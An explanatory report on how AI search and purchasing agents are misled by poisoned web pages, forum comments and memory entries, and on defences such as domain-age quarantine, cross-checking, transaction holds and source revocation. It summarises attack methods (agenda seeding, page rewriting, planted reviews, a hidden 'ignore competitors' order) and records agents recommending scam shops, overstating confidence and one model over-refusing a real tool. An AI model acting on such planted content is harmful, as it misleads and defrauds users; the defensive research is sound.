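# Defending AI agents against poisoned retrieval sources: vetting, cross-checking, holding actions and revoking sources

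## What a poisoned source is and how an agent comes to read one

An AI agent is a system that searches, reads and acts on someone's behalf, using tools such as a search engine, a web browser, an email account or a payment card. Most agents run on a large language model whose training ended at some past date and did not include this morning's prices or a company's private files, so the agent fetches outside content as it works. A source is any domain, account, database or feed that supplies this content. The simplest form of this is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds documents that match a question and adds them to the model's input before the model answers.

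A poisoned source holds content that somebody planted or altered to mislead the agents that read it. The source's owner may be responsible, as with a fraudster's own shop, or innocent, as with a respectable forum where a stranger has planted one false comment. An honest mistake on a supplier's page does not make it a poisoned source, although the mistake can cost the buyer just as much.

Researchers first studied this attack on stored collections of documents, before agents began shopping online. In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Wei Zou and colleagues planted texts in databases of up to millions of documents. About five texts per question were usually enough to make an undefended system give the answer the attacker had picked. Each text had to match the question closely enough for the search step to return it, and then lead the model to the false answer. On the open web, an attacker can publish without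 anyone's permission. But Luo, Chen and colleagues observe in *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) that such an attacker usually doesn't know the user's exact queries or the model behind the agent, and so has to write for a range of likely questions.

### One purchase, step by step

In this invented example, a university laboratory has an agent that buys its supplies. The lab manager asks the agent to find a centrifuge, a machine that spins samples to separate them, and accept the best offer. The agent finds an unfamiliar site that lists one for $4,000, less than the laboratory's usual dealers charge.

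The agent starts by turning the request into queries and sending them to a search engine, which returns a ranked list with little information for judging the results. In the test environment that Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) built for *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, a search returned titles, addresses and timestamps, and the agent had to take a separate action to open any page. An attacker who can influence the ranking therefore has a good chance of choosing what the agent reads. Sellers already practise generative engine optimisation (GEO), which means shaping web content so that AI systems find and cite it, and the same techniques work as well for false pages as for true ones. Luo and colleagues list advertisements, compromised search proxies and malicious search tools as ways for an attacker to occupy a result slot directly, without competing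 for a high ranking.

Next the agent opens some of the results. A few may belong to the attacker. Others belong to someone else but let visitors add text, as forums, question-and-answer sites and online encyclopedias do. Attackers like these pages because they already rank well. Luo and colleagues describe an attack named WARP that rewrote about 13 words on one frequently retrieved page of this kind, after which agents fetched the page in 57% to 76% of research runs. In the centrifuge example, the attacker could reply to an old forum thread about laboratory equipment with a two-line comment recommending the $4,000 site. Checking the age or reputation of the forum's domain would not reveal the problem.

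The agent then places the text of the opened pages in the model's input, alongside the manager's request. It may also add stored documents, such as a folder of old quotations. A forged quotation that a colleague filed there last month will look like the laboratory's own record. The agent may also load its memory, the notes it keeps between tasks. Suppose it noted in March that the site "ships reliably" because of a planted review. In June it will still read that note, without the review attached, even if the review has since been deleted. Bi and colleagues credit AgentPoison, a 2024 attack by Chen and colleagues, with extending poisoning to agents' memories and knowledge bases.

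The model reasons over all this input and often searches again. What it has read so far shapes its next queries, so planted text can steer the research as well as the conclusion. Luo and colleagues built an attack on this loop and named it agenda seeding. The planted page introduces a made-up measure of quality and contains no instructions. A buying guide might claim that careful buyers compare centrifuges by their "rotor fatigue index". The only pages that mention this index praise the $4,000 machine, so an agent that searches for it will find those pages.

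In the last step, the agent acts by filling in the order form and paying. An agent can read a false page without reaching this step. Bi and colleagues record separately whether an agent saw a fake brand, treated it as a candidate, obtained outside evidence about it, endorsed it in the final answer, or dropped it after checking. Separating these outcomes matters because a defence that fails to keep a false page out of the input may still prevent the payment.

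### Hidden commands and plain lies

Planted text can contain orders for an agent or false information, and many defences deal only with orders. In *Attacks by Content* (2025), Michael Schlichtkrull, a computer scientist at Queen Mary University of London, classifies attacks in a two-by-two table. One division is between direct attacks, which the model's own user types, and indirect attacks, which the model picks up from a document. The other is between malicious instructions and malicious data. The examples below paraphrase his.

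| | Direct: the user types it | Indirect: the agent retrieves it |
|---|---|---|
| **Instructions** | Classic prompt injection: a user orders the model to play a character that has no rules | Indirect prompt injection: a recipe page contains an order to send bitcoin to a stranger |
| **Data** | Persuasive adversarial prompt: a user wraps a forbidden request in a story about a grandmother | Attack by content: a page promises free flights for life in return for a bitcoin payment |

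Poisoned sources belong in the right-hand column. From here on, "prompt injection" means indirect prompt injection, where instructions are hidden in content that an agent reads. An attack by content contains no instructions and instead misleads the agent with false or slanted information, even if it only leaves out an inconvenient detail.

Schlichtkrull illustrates the difference with an agent that has to buy airline tickets. One website offers tickets for £100 and tells the reader to ignore its competitors even if they are cheaper. A filter can look for this order, which conflicts with what the user wants, because developers can train a model to recognise extra instructions in a retrieved document. Another website also offers tickets for £100 but promises to refund 90% of the price after three days. If the promise is true, the ticket costs £10 and the agent should probably buy it, but if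 it is a lie, the ticket costs £100 and the agent has picked the wrong seller. The text is identical in both cases, so a filter that examines only the text can't tell whether the promise is true.

A stricter filter would not help much. One that blocked every generous offer would also block honest sellers, and an agent that nobody could persuade of anything would be no use for finding a cheap ticket. Schlichtkrull therefore regards persuadability as a feature, and sees the problem as working out what not to be persuaded by. Style is a poor guide, because language models can imitate trustworthy prose, and he cites research in which human experts did no better than chance at spotting deception from surface form. The agent has to look for evidence outside the document, about both the claim and whoever makes it. Agents do not reliably do this unprompted. In his own trial, each of 19 unprotected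 models passed on more than half of the attacks.

The $4,000 centrifuge poses the same difficulty. Surplus stock from a bankrupt laboratory would explain the price, as would a new dealer's discount to attract its first customers, or fraud. Filters for hidden commands are still worth having because agents do encounter them, but a clean result doesn't show which explanation is right.

*AI Agent Traps* (2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind, classifies hostile content by what it targets: the agent's perception, reasoning, memory or actions, the interactions among many agents, or the human supervisor. An attack by content mostly targets reasoning, and the planted note about reliable shipping targets memory.

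### Apollo-9 and the fake shops

In March 2026 the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV showed on its consumer-rights programme how little an attack by content requires. In its account, which the news site Huanqiu reposted as *3·15晚会曝光!有人向AI“投毒”,你搜索的答案可能是广告*, an industry insider bought a GEO program on an online marketplace. He invented a fitness tracker, the Apollo-9, with "quantum entanglement sensing" and "black-hole-grade" battery life. The program wrote more than ten promotional articles and posted two of them to accounts he had prepared. Two hours later he asked a chatbot about the Apollo-9 by name. Drawing on an article posted that morning, it repeated the invented features and said the device was suitable for older users.

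This test was easy to fail because nobody else had written about the product. Over the next three days the insider published 11 more articles, of which eight posed as expert reviews, two as industry rankings and one as a user's review. He then ran a harder test by asking for recommendations of smart health bracelets in general, so that the Apollo-9 had to compete with real products. Two chatbots placed it high on their lists.

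The insider expected the models to cross-check articles against one another, so he wanted the ones he supplied to be numerous and varied. According to Huanqiu, websites charge only some tens of yuan (a few dollars) to publish each such article. The television programme did not name the chatbots, and its demonstration used only a couple of queries, too few to establish how often the trick works.

In September 2026, Podqi, a company that protects brands against counterfeits, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity shopping questions about 151 brands: where to buy them, whether they ship abroad and which regional sites they run. Risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's, as Landymore reports in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (2026). Of the answers that included a risky site, 57% recommended shopping there,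 34% showed the site without comment and 9% warned against it.

These figures, published in November, need some care. The test covered 6,795 answers, but Antipov (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*, notes that Podqi counted every mention of a risky site, including mentions that came with a warning. Podqi also classed abandoned domains as risky, alongside impostor shops and suspected sellers of counterfeits. An abandoned domain harms nobody while it is unused, but a fraudster who acquires it also gains the chatbot's recommendation. The overall rate fell from 12% to 7% between two rounds in the same month, so any single number may soon be out of date. Podqi, which sells protection against the problem it measured, also wrote the questions itself, so the test doesn't show how many real shoppers followed such links or lost money.

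For a purchasing agent, the pattern is probably more useful than the averages. Risky sites appeared in 16% of answers to questions about regional shops and international delivery, and the chatbots sometimes made up regional shops for brands that had none. Perplexity presented one unrelated site as the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and vouched for the goods. Well-known brands drew risky links about half as often as small ones. *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries*, by the security firm Netcraft, is consistent with this, although it used a different definition. It found that questions about the login pages of several of the largest banks and retail brands led to malicious links in 1.7% of answers. A specialist centrifuge maker is much more like a small brand than a large bank. Few pages discuss its products, so each false page makes up a larger share of what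 the agent reads.

The buyer may also lose more than the purchase price. TechSpot reports that ChatGPT's shopping results linked to clones of two British retailers' websites, Russell & Bromley and Dunelm. Such sites accept orders, deliver nothing and steal the buyer's payment details.

### The order of the defences

In the Apollo-9 and Podqi tests the chatbot only gave advice, and a person could still look at the web address before paying. When an agent pays by itself, no person makes that check, so the defences have to replace it. The early defences apply to many pages, so they need to be quick. The later ones apply only when the agent is about to act or has already acted, so they can be slower. For the centrifuge they run as follows.

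1. **Caution toward new domains and accounts.** Software checks how long ago the seller registered its domain. A young domain goes into quarantine, a period in which the agent may read the site but may not act on its word alone.
2. **Human vetting.** A member of staff examines the seller and decides whether it belongs on the allowlist, the list of sources that the agent may use.
3. **Cross-checking.** The agent looks for independent sources on the seller and the machine, meaning sources whose reports go back to different original observations or documents and that no one party controls. The 11 later Apollo-9 articles would count as one source.
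4. **Verification before the transaction.** The agent confirms the facts on which this particular payment depends, such as who owns the receiving bank account, through a channel that the seller does not control.
5. **A hold.** The order waits for a set time before it goes out, and the manager can cancel it.
6. **Revocation.** If the site turns out to be fraudulent, the laboratory withdraws its trust from the site and from everything the agent derived from it, including the note in memory that it "ships reliably".

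## How often unprotected agents believe a poisoned source

The simplest plan for the laboratory would be to add no defences and rely on the model to detect suspicious sites. Researchers have tested this approach by planting false pages among an agent's search results. They usually measure the attack success rate, which is the share of test cases in which the agent gives the answer or takes the action that the attacker wanted. Published rates range from 0% to more than 90%. The choice of model explains much of this variation. Much of the rest comes from the program around the model, the number of searches, the kind of lie, and whether the experimenters made sure that the agent would see the page.

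### One false article among thousands

In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built four artificial webs with 15,476 articles on 77 sites, all about invented companies, laws and events, so that a model couldn't answer from memory. The agent could run searches, which returned ten results each, and open articles, for up to 100 rounds. In half of the runs, the experimenters put one false article at the top of the first set of results and changed nothing else.

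One question was about the maximum fine under an invented law. At least four articles gave the correct figure of $2.5 million. One false article gave $8.7 million, cited a review that didn't exist and called the correct figure a common mistake. GPT-4o searched once, read the false article and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence. In some runs, GPT-5 read five or six articles, including true ones, and still gave the false figure.

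Over 587 questions, each run ten times with the false article and ten times without it, the article cut GPT-5's accuracy from 65.1% to 18.2%, o3's from 48.4% to 16.7%, o1's from 39.0% to 8.4% and GPT-4o's from 27.2% to 3.8%. Two smaller models, o4-mini and o1-mini, got almost nothing right in either condition, so their accuracy had little room to fall. GPT-5 made 6.45 tool calls per question without the false article and 6.61 with it, so the conflict between sources hardly led it to look further. The models' stated confidence stayed high. These results came despite a prompt that told the agents to be sceptical, warned of fabrications and asked them to compare several sources.

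People who used the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it. This is good evidence that the articles contained enough to answer the questions, but weaker evidence that people handle false articles better than models do. The sample was 50 questions from one of the four webs, and participants saw each question in both conditions, so some had probably seen the true answer before the false one. The models are also old by now, since OpenAI released all six in 2024 and 2025.

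Shah and Ozgur suspect that models treat the first search result as the strongest evidence, but they did not test this by moving the article. Later work casts doubt on this as the main explanation. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) moved false documents from the front of the results to the back, and the share of reports that adopted the false conclusion fell only from 66.2% to 64.5%. Telling an agent to distrust the top result would therefore probably achieve little.

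### Finding the page and accepting it

Zhu and colleagues measured separately how often an agent retrieved a planted page and how often it then accepted it. In their data the overall rate is exactly the product:

share of reports adopting the false conclusion = share of runs that retrieved a false document × share of those runs that adopted it

Two open-source research agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, were tested with the model Intern-S1-Pro. DeerFlow retrieved the false documents 94.0% of the time and believed them in 80.9% of those cases, so it was misled 76.0% of the time overall. WebThinker retrieved them 72.0% of the time and believed them in 76.4% of those cases, for an overall rate of 55.0%. WebThinker's rate was lower mostly because it retrieved the false documents less often, and only slightly because it judged them better.

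Salesforce's *Poisoning the Well* found that agents gave a planted answer much less often when they had to find the planted page themselves. The experiments used gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, two open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025, and questions from BrowseComp, which usually take many searches to answer. When the experimenters inserted a planted page directly into the search results, the agents returned exactly the planted answer about 80% of the time, whether the page appeared in the first search or the fifth. The experimenters then scattered 641 planted pages, one per question, among more than 100,000 clean ones. The larger model gave the planted answer to 22.9% of questions, and its accuracy fell from 21.9% to 9.0%. If it again accepted about 80% of the planted pages it read, it read one on somewhat more than a quarter of the questions. Less specific pages, each supporting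 a single fact from the question, still worked 18.5% of the time.

These questions were so hard that the larger model failed nearly four in five of them with no attacker present. An agent that hasn't found its own answer has little to check a page's answer against, so the rates may be lower on easy questions. A question about a specialist centrifuge from an unknown dealer is closer to the hard ones.

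The planted pages also made the agents search less and report more confidence. Salesforce describes the agents switching from looking for an answer to checking the one on the page, then often reporting that answer even when they had found nothing to support it. The number of searches fell here, while GPT-5's barely changed in the Synthetic Web test, but a suspicious page did not make the agent investigate much further in either experiment. Operators therefore can't rely on a rule that sends an order to a human only when the agent says it is unsure. Asking the model to grade its finished answer is no better. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, had models rate the credibility of their own answers about consumer technology from 0 to 1. Where the attack had succeeded, the models rated their answers 0.61 on average, while an outside grader who did not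 know about the attack gave them 0.30.

It is much less clear how often agents encounter bad pages in ordinary use. *SAFESEARCH* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sampled 8,933 top-ranked search results and traced 380 of them, or 4.3%, to content farms or similarly unreliable sites. It also asked an agent 1,000 health questions with and without search. The agent's yes-or-no answer changed on 46 of them, often towards accepting a risky or unproven treatment. The study covered low-quality pages in general, and probably few of them were written to target agents.

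### The program around the model

A scaffold is the program that turns a model into an agent, deciding when it searches and what it sees. Dong and colleagues compared three scaffolds across 17 models, mostly in September 2025. They used 300 test cases, 60 for each of five risks: hidden instructions, harmful output, bias, advertising and misinformation. In each case, they added one unreliable website, written by a language model, to the end of the first list of genuine search results.

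With GPT-4.1-mini, the attack succeeded in 90.5% of cases when the program searched for the user's question and gave the model the results. The rate fell to 77.8% when the model could call the search tool itself, up to three times, and to 57.4% in a deep-research scaffold that splits the question into parts and adds a reflection step between searches.

Much of the deep-research scaffold's advantage came from searching more. Dong and colleagues repeated the comparison with a budget of three, six or nine searches, first letting the agent stop early and then forcing it to use the whole budget. The table gives the attack success rate for GPT-4.1-mini.

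| Scaffold | 3 searches | 6 searches | 9 searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, agent may stop early | 74.6% | 74.0% | 74.3% |
| Tool calling, full budget forced | 49.9% | 43.7% | 36.7% |
| Deep research, agent may stop early | 63.2% | 58.3% | 57.0% |
| Deep research, full budget forced | 59.4% | 56.4% | 46.2% |

A larger budget made no difference to a tool-calling agent that could stop early, because it stopped early anyway. Forcing it to run nine searches halved the rate at which it believed the poisoned source, without changing the model, and left the simple scaffold safer than the elaborate one. The extra searches take time and money on every task, including the great majority where nothing is wrong.

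The design probably makes this defence look more effective than it is. The bad website appeared only in the first search, so every further search diluted it with clean pages. An attacker who also had pages for the follow-up questions would avoid this dilution. Luo and colleagues report that their Breadcrumbing attack, which adds one controlled entry to the results of every search, raises the success rate significantly.

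Headline rates such as 90.5% would overstate the effect of a random false page, because Dong and colleagues kept a test case only if its website had already fooled a small model, Qwen3-8B. On the other hand, their pages may be less persuasive than a real fraudster's, because they did not ask the page generator to be persuasive.

### Long research gives a false page more chances

More searching can also help the attacker, since an agent that reads for an hour takes many notes and may reuse any of them. Zhu and colleagues tested this in July 2026 with 100 research tasks. For each task, they invented a false conclusion and generated documents supporting it in the style of papers, news articles, blogs or forum posts. One task was about simulating catalysts in an electric field. The false documents claimed that a feature of the chemistry program Gaussian solved the problem automatically, and they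 cited an invented figure that 92% of research groups had adopted it.

No report endorsed the false conclusion when no documents were planted. One planted document raised the share to 54.7%, averaged over DeerFlow and WebThinker, each run with three models. Three documents raised it to 61.0%, and five did not raise it further. Reports that only quoted or refuted the conclusion were not counted.

The documents' appearance mattered more than their number. Documents that looked like papers succeeded in 61.0% of reports, while forum posts making the same claim succeeded in 37.5%. Attributing a document to a little-known publisher instead of a prestigious one lowered the rate from 61.0% to 46.2%. The publisher had a much larger effect on Google's Gemini Deep Research, a commercial product, which adopted 54% of the conclusions from prestigious sources and 8% of those from obscure ones. Attackers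 can exploit this because they choose the publisher's name shown on the page.

Timing had the largest effect. Poisoned documents succeeded in 40.5% of reports when they arrived at the start of the research and in 85.5% when they arrived just before the final writing. This is probably because an agent that reads a false claim early can still come across sources that contradict it, while an agent that reads one at the end writes the report without reading anything further. An agent that vets its sources only at the start of a purchase is therefore exposed if it opens another page before checkout.

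The pages an agent reads early can also steer its later searches. In *FORGE*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote sets of documents that together support a false story. Each document argues from an uncontroversial premise to one step of the story and builds on the steps in the others. An agent that reads some of them while planning tends to choose sub-questions that fit the story, and searching on those sub-questions brings up more of the set. As the research went deeper, what began as a slant appeared in the reports as fact. The experiment was small, with 25 questions, and used models of the GPT-4.1 generation. Reminding the agent of the original question whenever it planned a follow-up roughly halved the damage on ten of the questions.

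Luo and colleagues tried a related defence against agenda seeding, the attack in which the attacker invents a measure of quality. The defence discarded follow-up searches that strayed too far from the user's question. The attacker's product was still the top recommendation in 20.0% of runs, the same rate as without the defence. A search for an invented measure such as a "rotor fatigue index" looks relevant when the task is to choose a centrifuge.

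Planted text can mislead an agent even when it is true. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) added accurate documents that answered a slightly different question from the one asked, and accuracy fell by 5.9 points on average and by up to 17.3. An accurate page about the price of a smaller centrifuge could mislead the laboratory's agent in the same way.

Agents can also supply one another with bad evidence. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*. Their agents exchanged messages, kept memories and published to a shared simulated web, and a few were told to promote invented claims. An agent that accepted a claim published an article supporting it, which other agents found when they searched. Across ten models, up to 96.0% of the agents not told to promote a claim accepted it.

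### Recognising a bad source without acting on it

It would be natural to blame these failures on models that can't tell true pages from false ones, but often they can. Zhu and colleagues kept a false document only if five models with search access had each classified it as misleading. Those five included all three models that went on to power DeerFlow and WebThinker. The same models recognised the documents when asked about them directly and then adopted their conclusions in more than half of the reports. (Because of this selection, the result does not show that models recognise every false document. It shows that recognising one is not enough.)

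Dong and colleagues call this a knowledge-action gap, and found it in GPT-4.1-mini as well. When the model was used only to filter search results, it caught 44.2% of the planted websites, which cut the attack success rate roughly in half. But when it had to answer the user's question as an agent, it let the same kind of page through in up to 90.5% of cases. Such a filter is worth having, even though it misses more than half of the planted pages. It would miss more of a careful forger's pages, because most of the sites it caught were barely disguised.

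Warnings in the prompt are the cheapest way to try to close the gap. Dong and colleagues found that a reminder about unreliable websites was largely ineffective. More detailed instructions on how to check sources, tried on newer models, have done better:

- Chen and colleagues used a prompt based on guidance from OWASP, a software-security organisation. It lowered the attack success rate from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, from 20.1% to 12.9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax-M2.7.
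- Zhu and colleagues told DeerFlow to treat retrieved claims as unverified until reliable evidence supported them. Adoption fell from 60–76%, depending on the model, to 37–57%.
- Luo and colleagues asked two models to rely only on claims that several independent sources supported. Agenda seeding then succeeded in 8.8% of runs instead of 20.0%. But the models also became less useful when nobody was attacking: they picked the best product in 86.2% of clean runs, down from 100%, mostly because they stopped recommending anything.

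Another defence is to check the finished report. Zhu and colleagues gave each DeerFlow report to a second agent, built on the same model, which searched for evidence on every important claim and corrected or removed what it could not support. This reduced adoption to between 20% and 58%. Combining the check with the warning reduced adoption to 15% for one model, but adoption for Intern-S1-Pro was 62%, higher than with either defence alone. The second agent searched the same contaminated collection as the first, so it could find the false documents again and treat them as confirmation. A checker therefore needs evidence that the attacker has not already reached.

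### Better models or outside checks

Some evidence suggests that the problem will fade as models improve. Dong and colleagues found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were generally more resistant. In tests from November 2025, attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with tool calling succeeded 4.6% of the time. Chen and colleagues asked 13 models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, planted promotional content in several ways, and counted how often the answer recommended the attacker's product. The rates they reported by June 2026 were 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.8% for GPT-5.4-mini. Crude promotion also rarely worked against the newest models in these experiments, Qwen3.8-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi-K3. When Luo and colleagues planted three pages that just called the wrong product the best, the attack succeeded against these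 models in 0% of runs where honest pages were plentiful and 6% where they were scarce.

The averages hide large differences, though, even between models from one developer. The table gives the rates that Chen and colleagues measured.

| Developer | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 0.0% | Claude Haiku 4.5: 12.5% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4-mini: 0.8% | GPT-5.4-nano: 6.4% |
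| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Pro: 9.1% | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: 20.1% |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 21.2% | Gemini 3.5 Flash: 25.8% |

A company that moves its purchasing agent to a smaller model to save money may therefore lose some protection against poisoned sources without knowing it. General ability doesn't reliably predict resistance either. Of the three models that Zhu and colleagues ran in WebThinker, DeepSeek-V4 Pro scored highest on a general intelligence index but adopted the most false conclusions (60%).

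An agent that resists one kind of false claim can still accept another. In tests by Chen and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini almost never recommended a planted product. They then asked about add-on "skills" for AI agents, where a recommendation is an install command. With three planted pages praising a skill that did not exist, GPT-5.4-mini recommended it in 17 of 18 cases and the newer GPT-5.5 in 16 of 18. GPT-5.4-mini had searched very little in the main test, which suggests that it was relying on information from its training, and that would work only for familiar products.

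Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted none of the 18, but it was too cautious in a related test on skills for OpenClaw, a real agent program. In ten cases with no attack, it never gave a useful answer, and in eight of them it wrongly rejected OpenClaw or its skills. These samples are small.

The three newest models show a similar split. Agenda seeding, which needed no more pages than the crude promotion, made the attacker's product the top choice in 16% of runs when honest pages were plentiful and 28% when they were scarce. When honest pages were scarce, Qwen3.8-Flash ranked the attacker's product first in 47.5% of runs and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 7.5%. Luo and colleagues ran these models with thinking mode off, so the results may understate what the models can do.

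None of these experiments included the strongest models of late 2026, which may well do better. But a very low failure rate on a fixed test would not show that a model is safe from poisoned sources. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had no failures in 264 attacked cases, which by a standard rule of thumb (three divided by the number of cases) is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1%. That limit applies only to attacks like those in the test, where the researchers wrote the pages in advance and used the same ones on every model. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack around it, can keep rewriting a page until it works.

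The harm from a given success rate depends on how often the agent encounters planted pages. Suppose, for illustration, that the laboratory's agent encounters 20 in a year and that each successful attack costs the laboratory a $4,000 order. It would lose $40,000 a year at a 50% success rate and $4,000 at 5%. Choosing a resistant model is therefore probably the most valuable decision a builder can make, and testing models for resistance costs little. But the remaining risk comes from unfamiliar products and sellers, about which a model has the least information, and that risk can change whenever the developer updates the model.

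So builders should probably use the best model they can afford and still enforce checks from outside it. The forced-search experiment is a small example. The prompt in *Synthetic Web* asked agents to compare sources but didn't require it, and they mostly carried on as before. GPT-4.1-mini did better once the program required all nine searches, because it could no longer stop after one convincing page.

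## Treating new domains and new accounts with caution

Checking how long a source has existed takes very little effort and doesn't depend on the model's judgement of the page. A fraudster can build a convincing online shop in an afternoon, but building up a history takes longer.

New domains carry more risk. Interisle's *Malicious Registrations in the Domain Name Market* counts nearly 85 million domains registered in 2025 under generic endings such as .com. By mid-May 2026, blocklists (shared lists of addresses that security researchers have caught in some abuse) included 8.5 million of them, or 10%. Interisle, a consulting firm, estimates that the true share is nearer 20%, allowing for later listings and domains the lists missed. Infoblox's *The Cybercrime Machine* rates nearly 25% of 120 million newly observed domains as high or critical risk. A risk rating is a looser standard than a blocklist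 entry because it is partly a prediction, and Infoblox sells protection against such domains. The problem also seems to be growing. Spamhaus' *Domain Reputation Updates* reports 3.37 million malicious and suspicious listings for April to September 2026, up 56.6%.

These totals cover spam, malware and stolen passwords as well as shops. Bitaab, Karimi and colleagues (2025) give the best figure for shops alone in *SCAMMAGNIFIER*. They took a daily feed of new domains from May 2023 to June 2024, gave each site at least 14 days to add content, and ran a classifier on the 1,155,237 working shops they found. It classified 46,746 of them, or 4%, as fraudulent. In a separate trial the classifier detected only 59% of fraudulent shops, so the true share may be nearer 7%.

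### What each signal costs to fake

The registry that keeps the master list for an ending such as .com records each domain's registration date, which anyone can look up and a seller can't backdate. *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (Mashood and Nabeel, 2026) covers 1.52 million domains that at least five security scanners flagged between January and May 2026. The domains that attackers registered themselves had a median age of 60 days at first detection. Scanners caught 7.4% within a day of registration and 29.9% within a week, but one in ten was more than 403 days old. An attacker who wants an older domain can register one now and wait, which costs little more than the fees. The study can't show how many attackers wait for years, because it classed every domain at least three years old as a hijacked legitimate site. About 10% of the records also had no usable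 date.

Certificate logs give a second way to estimate a domain's age. A site needs a certificate to offer encrypted connections, and Chrome requires issuers to record publicly trusted certificates in open logs. The first entry shows roughly when somebody prepared the domain for visitors. Certificates are often free, and a patient attacker can get one on the first day and let the log entry age along with the domain, so the log is mainly useful when the registration date is missing.

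A domain's first appearance in a web crawl is harder to fake because a crawler can store the page as well as the date. An archived copy may show whether the domain sold centrifuges two years ago, something else, or nothing. To pass this check, an attacker has to put up a plausible shop early and keep it running, although a language model makes the writing easy. Crawlers miss many small legitimate sites, so a missing record is weak evidence of fraud.

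A popularity rank takes longer to earn because it depends on traffic. Tranco, the list researchers usually use, ranks a million domains and combines several sources to make manipulation harder. Even so, 4,422 of the malicious domains that Mashood and Nabeel studied ranked in its top 500,000, and many of these were probably hijacked sites. Fraudulent shops also buy traffic. Bitaab and colleagues found that 29% of users reached such shops through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The rank is of little use for judging a specialist dealer, since an honest one may well have no rank either.

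On a platform where many people publish, the account matters more than the domain. Milner, Foster and colleagues built a tool for journalists that assesses the account behind a social-media link and ignores the platform's reputation (*A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification*, 2026). An account's creation date and posting history can help, but an attacker can prepare accounts in advance, buy old ones or steal them.

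An attacker who steals an account also gets its good history. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, reconstructed 12 attacks in which someone used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of existing software packages. A check that raises an alarm when a package has a new publisher raised none for the 21 malicious releases with a known or inferred publisher, because the attackers used accounts that had published the package before. A change in the account's details was a better signal in the attack on axios, a widely used JavaScript package, where the attacker had replaced the account's e-mail address. An alarm on that change would have caught both malicious releases, but it would also have gone off 17 other times across 12 packages, and the attacker could have avoided it by leaving the address unchanged.

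Registration records offer weaker clues. The scam-site detector in *LOKI* (2025) also checks how soon the registration expires, whether the registrar (the company that sold the domain) is cheap, and whether the owner's name is hidden. An attacker can change all of these for a small fee.

The merchant ID, which a payment processor gives a seller, is much harder to replace. Processors ask for business details, personal identification and a bank account before they issue one, so fraudsters reuse the IDs they have. Bitaab and colleagues traced 974 domains to a single merchant ID and more than half of their linked fraudulent shops to ten IDs. When they added a list of known bad IDs to their classifier, it caught 76.7% of fraudulent shops instead of 59.3%, with no extra false alarms. The check misses a fraudster's first shop, and it doesn't work on the many shops that process cards on their own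 servers, where an outsider can't see the ID.

### From a score to a decision

Software can combine these signals before the agent relies on a page. The points and limits below are examples, and an operator would set its own from its records.

1. **Look up.** The software follows any redirects and checks both the domain that shows the offer and the domain that takes the payment. Bitaab and colleagues found 263 fraudulent shops that sent the buyer through a second domain at checkout, probably to hide the first one from the payment processor.
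2. **Score.** A domain gets three points if it is under 30 days old or has no registration date, and two if it is under a year old. It gets two points if no crawl older than 90 days shows the present shop, three more if an older crawl shows a different business, and one if it has no popularity rank.
3. **Quarantine.** Four points or more put the domain in quarantine. The agent may still compare its price with others but may not pay, and any note it keeps in memory has to carry the source's name and its quarantined status.
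4. **Release or refuse.** When the period ends, the software repeats the look-up. It refuses a domain that has since appeared on a blocklist. It releases one only if something beyond the passage of time supports it, such as a known merchant ID with a clean record or a staff member's approval.

Suppose the seller of the $4,000 centrifuge registered its domain five weeks ago. The domain gets two points for its age, two for having no older crawl and one for having no rank, so it goes into quarantine. A small dealer that has sold centrifuges from the same site for ten years gets one point at most. A domain that belonged to a florist until last month gets at least five, even if its registration date is old.

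The software should repeat the look-up just before checkout to catch pages that the agent opened late. It should also score each account separately on forums and marketplaces, where every account shares the platform's domain.

### Most quarantined shops are honest

A simple rule shows why the procedure quarantines new shops instead of refusing them. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of shops are fraudulent, and that 60% of fraudulent shops but only 5% of honest ones are under 30 days old. The software stops every shop under 30 days old. For 10,000 shops, the result is:

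| | Under 30 days: stopped | Older: allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Honest | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 610 | 9,390 | 10,000 |

The chance that a stopped shop is fraudulent is:

(0.02 × 0.60) ÷ (0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 0.012 ÷ 0.061 ≈ 20%

A new shop is therefore about ten times as likely as the average shop to be fraudulent, but four in five of the shops that the rule stops are honest. The rule also lets through 80 of the 200 frauds, or 40%. About 0.9% of the shops that pass are fraudulent, compared with 2% of all shops, which is a real improvement but still far from safe.

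The available measurements suggest that a real age rule would do somewhat worse. In the data from Bitaab and colleagues, about 4% to 7% of new shops were fraudulent, not 20%, so well over nine in ten of the shops stopped would be honest. The malicious domains that Mashood and Nabeel studied had a median age of 60 days when scanners first caught them, so fewer than half were under 30 days old. However, the new shops an agent meets are those that rank or advertise well for its query and offer a low price, and frauds are probably overrepresented among them.

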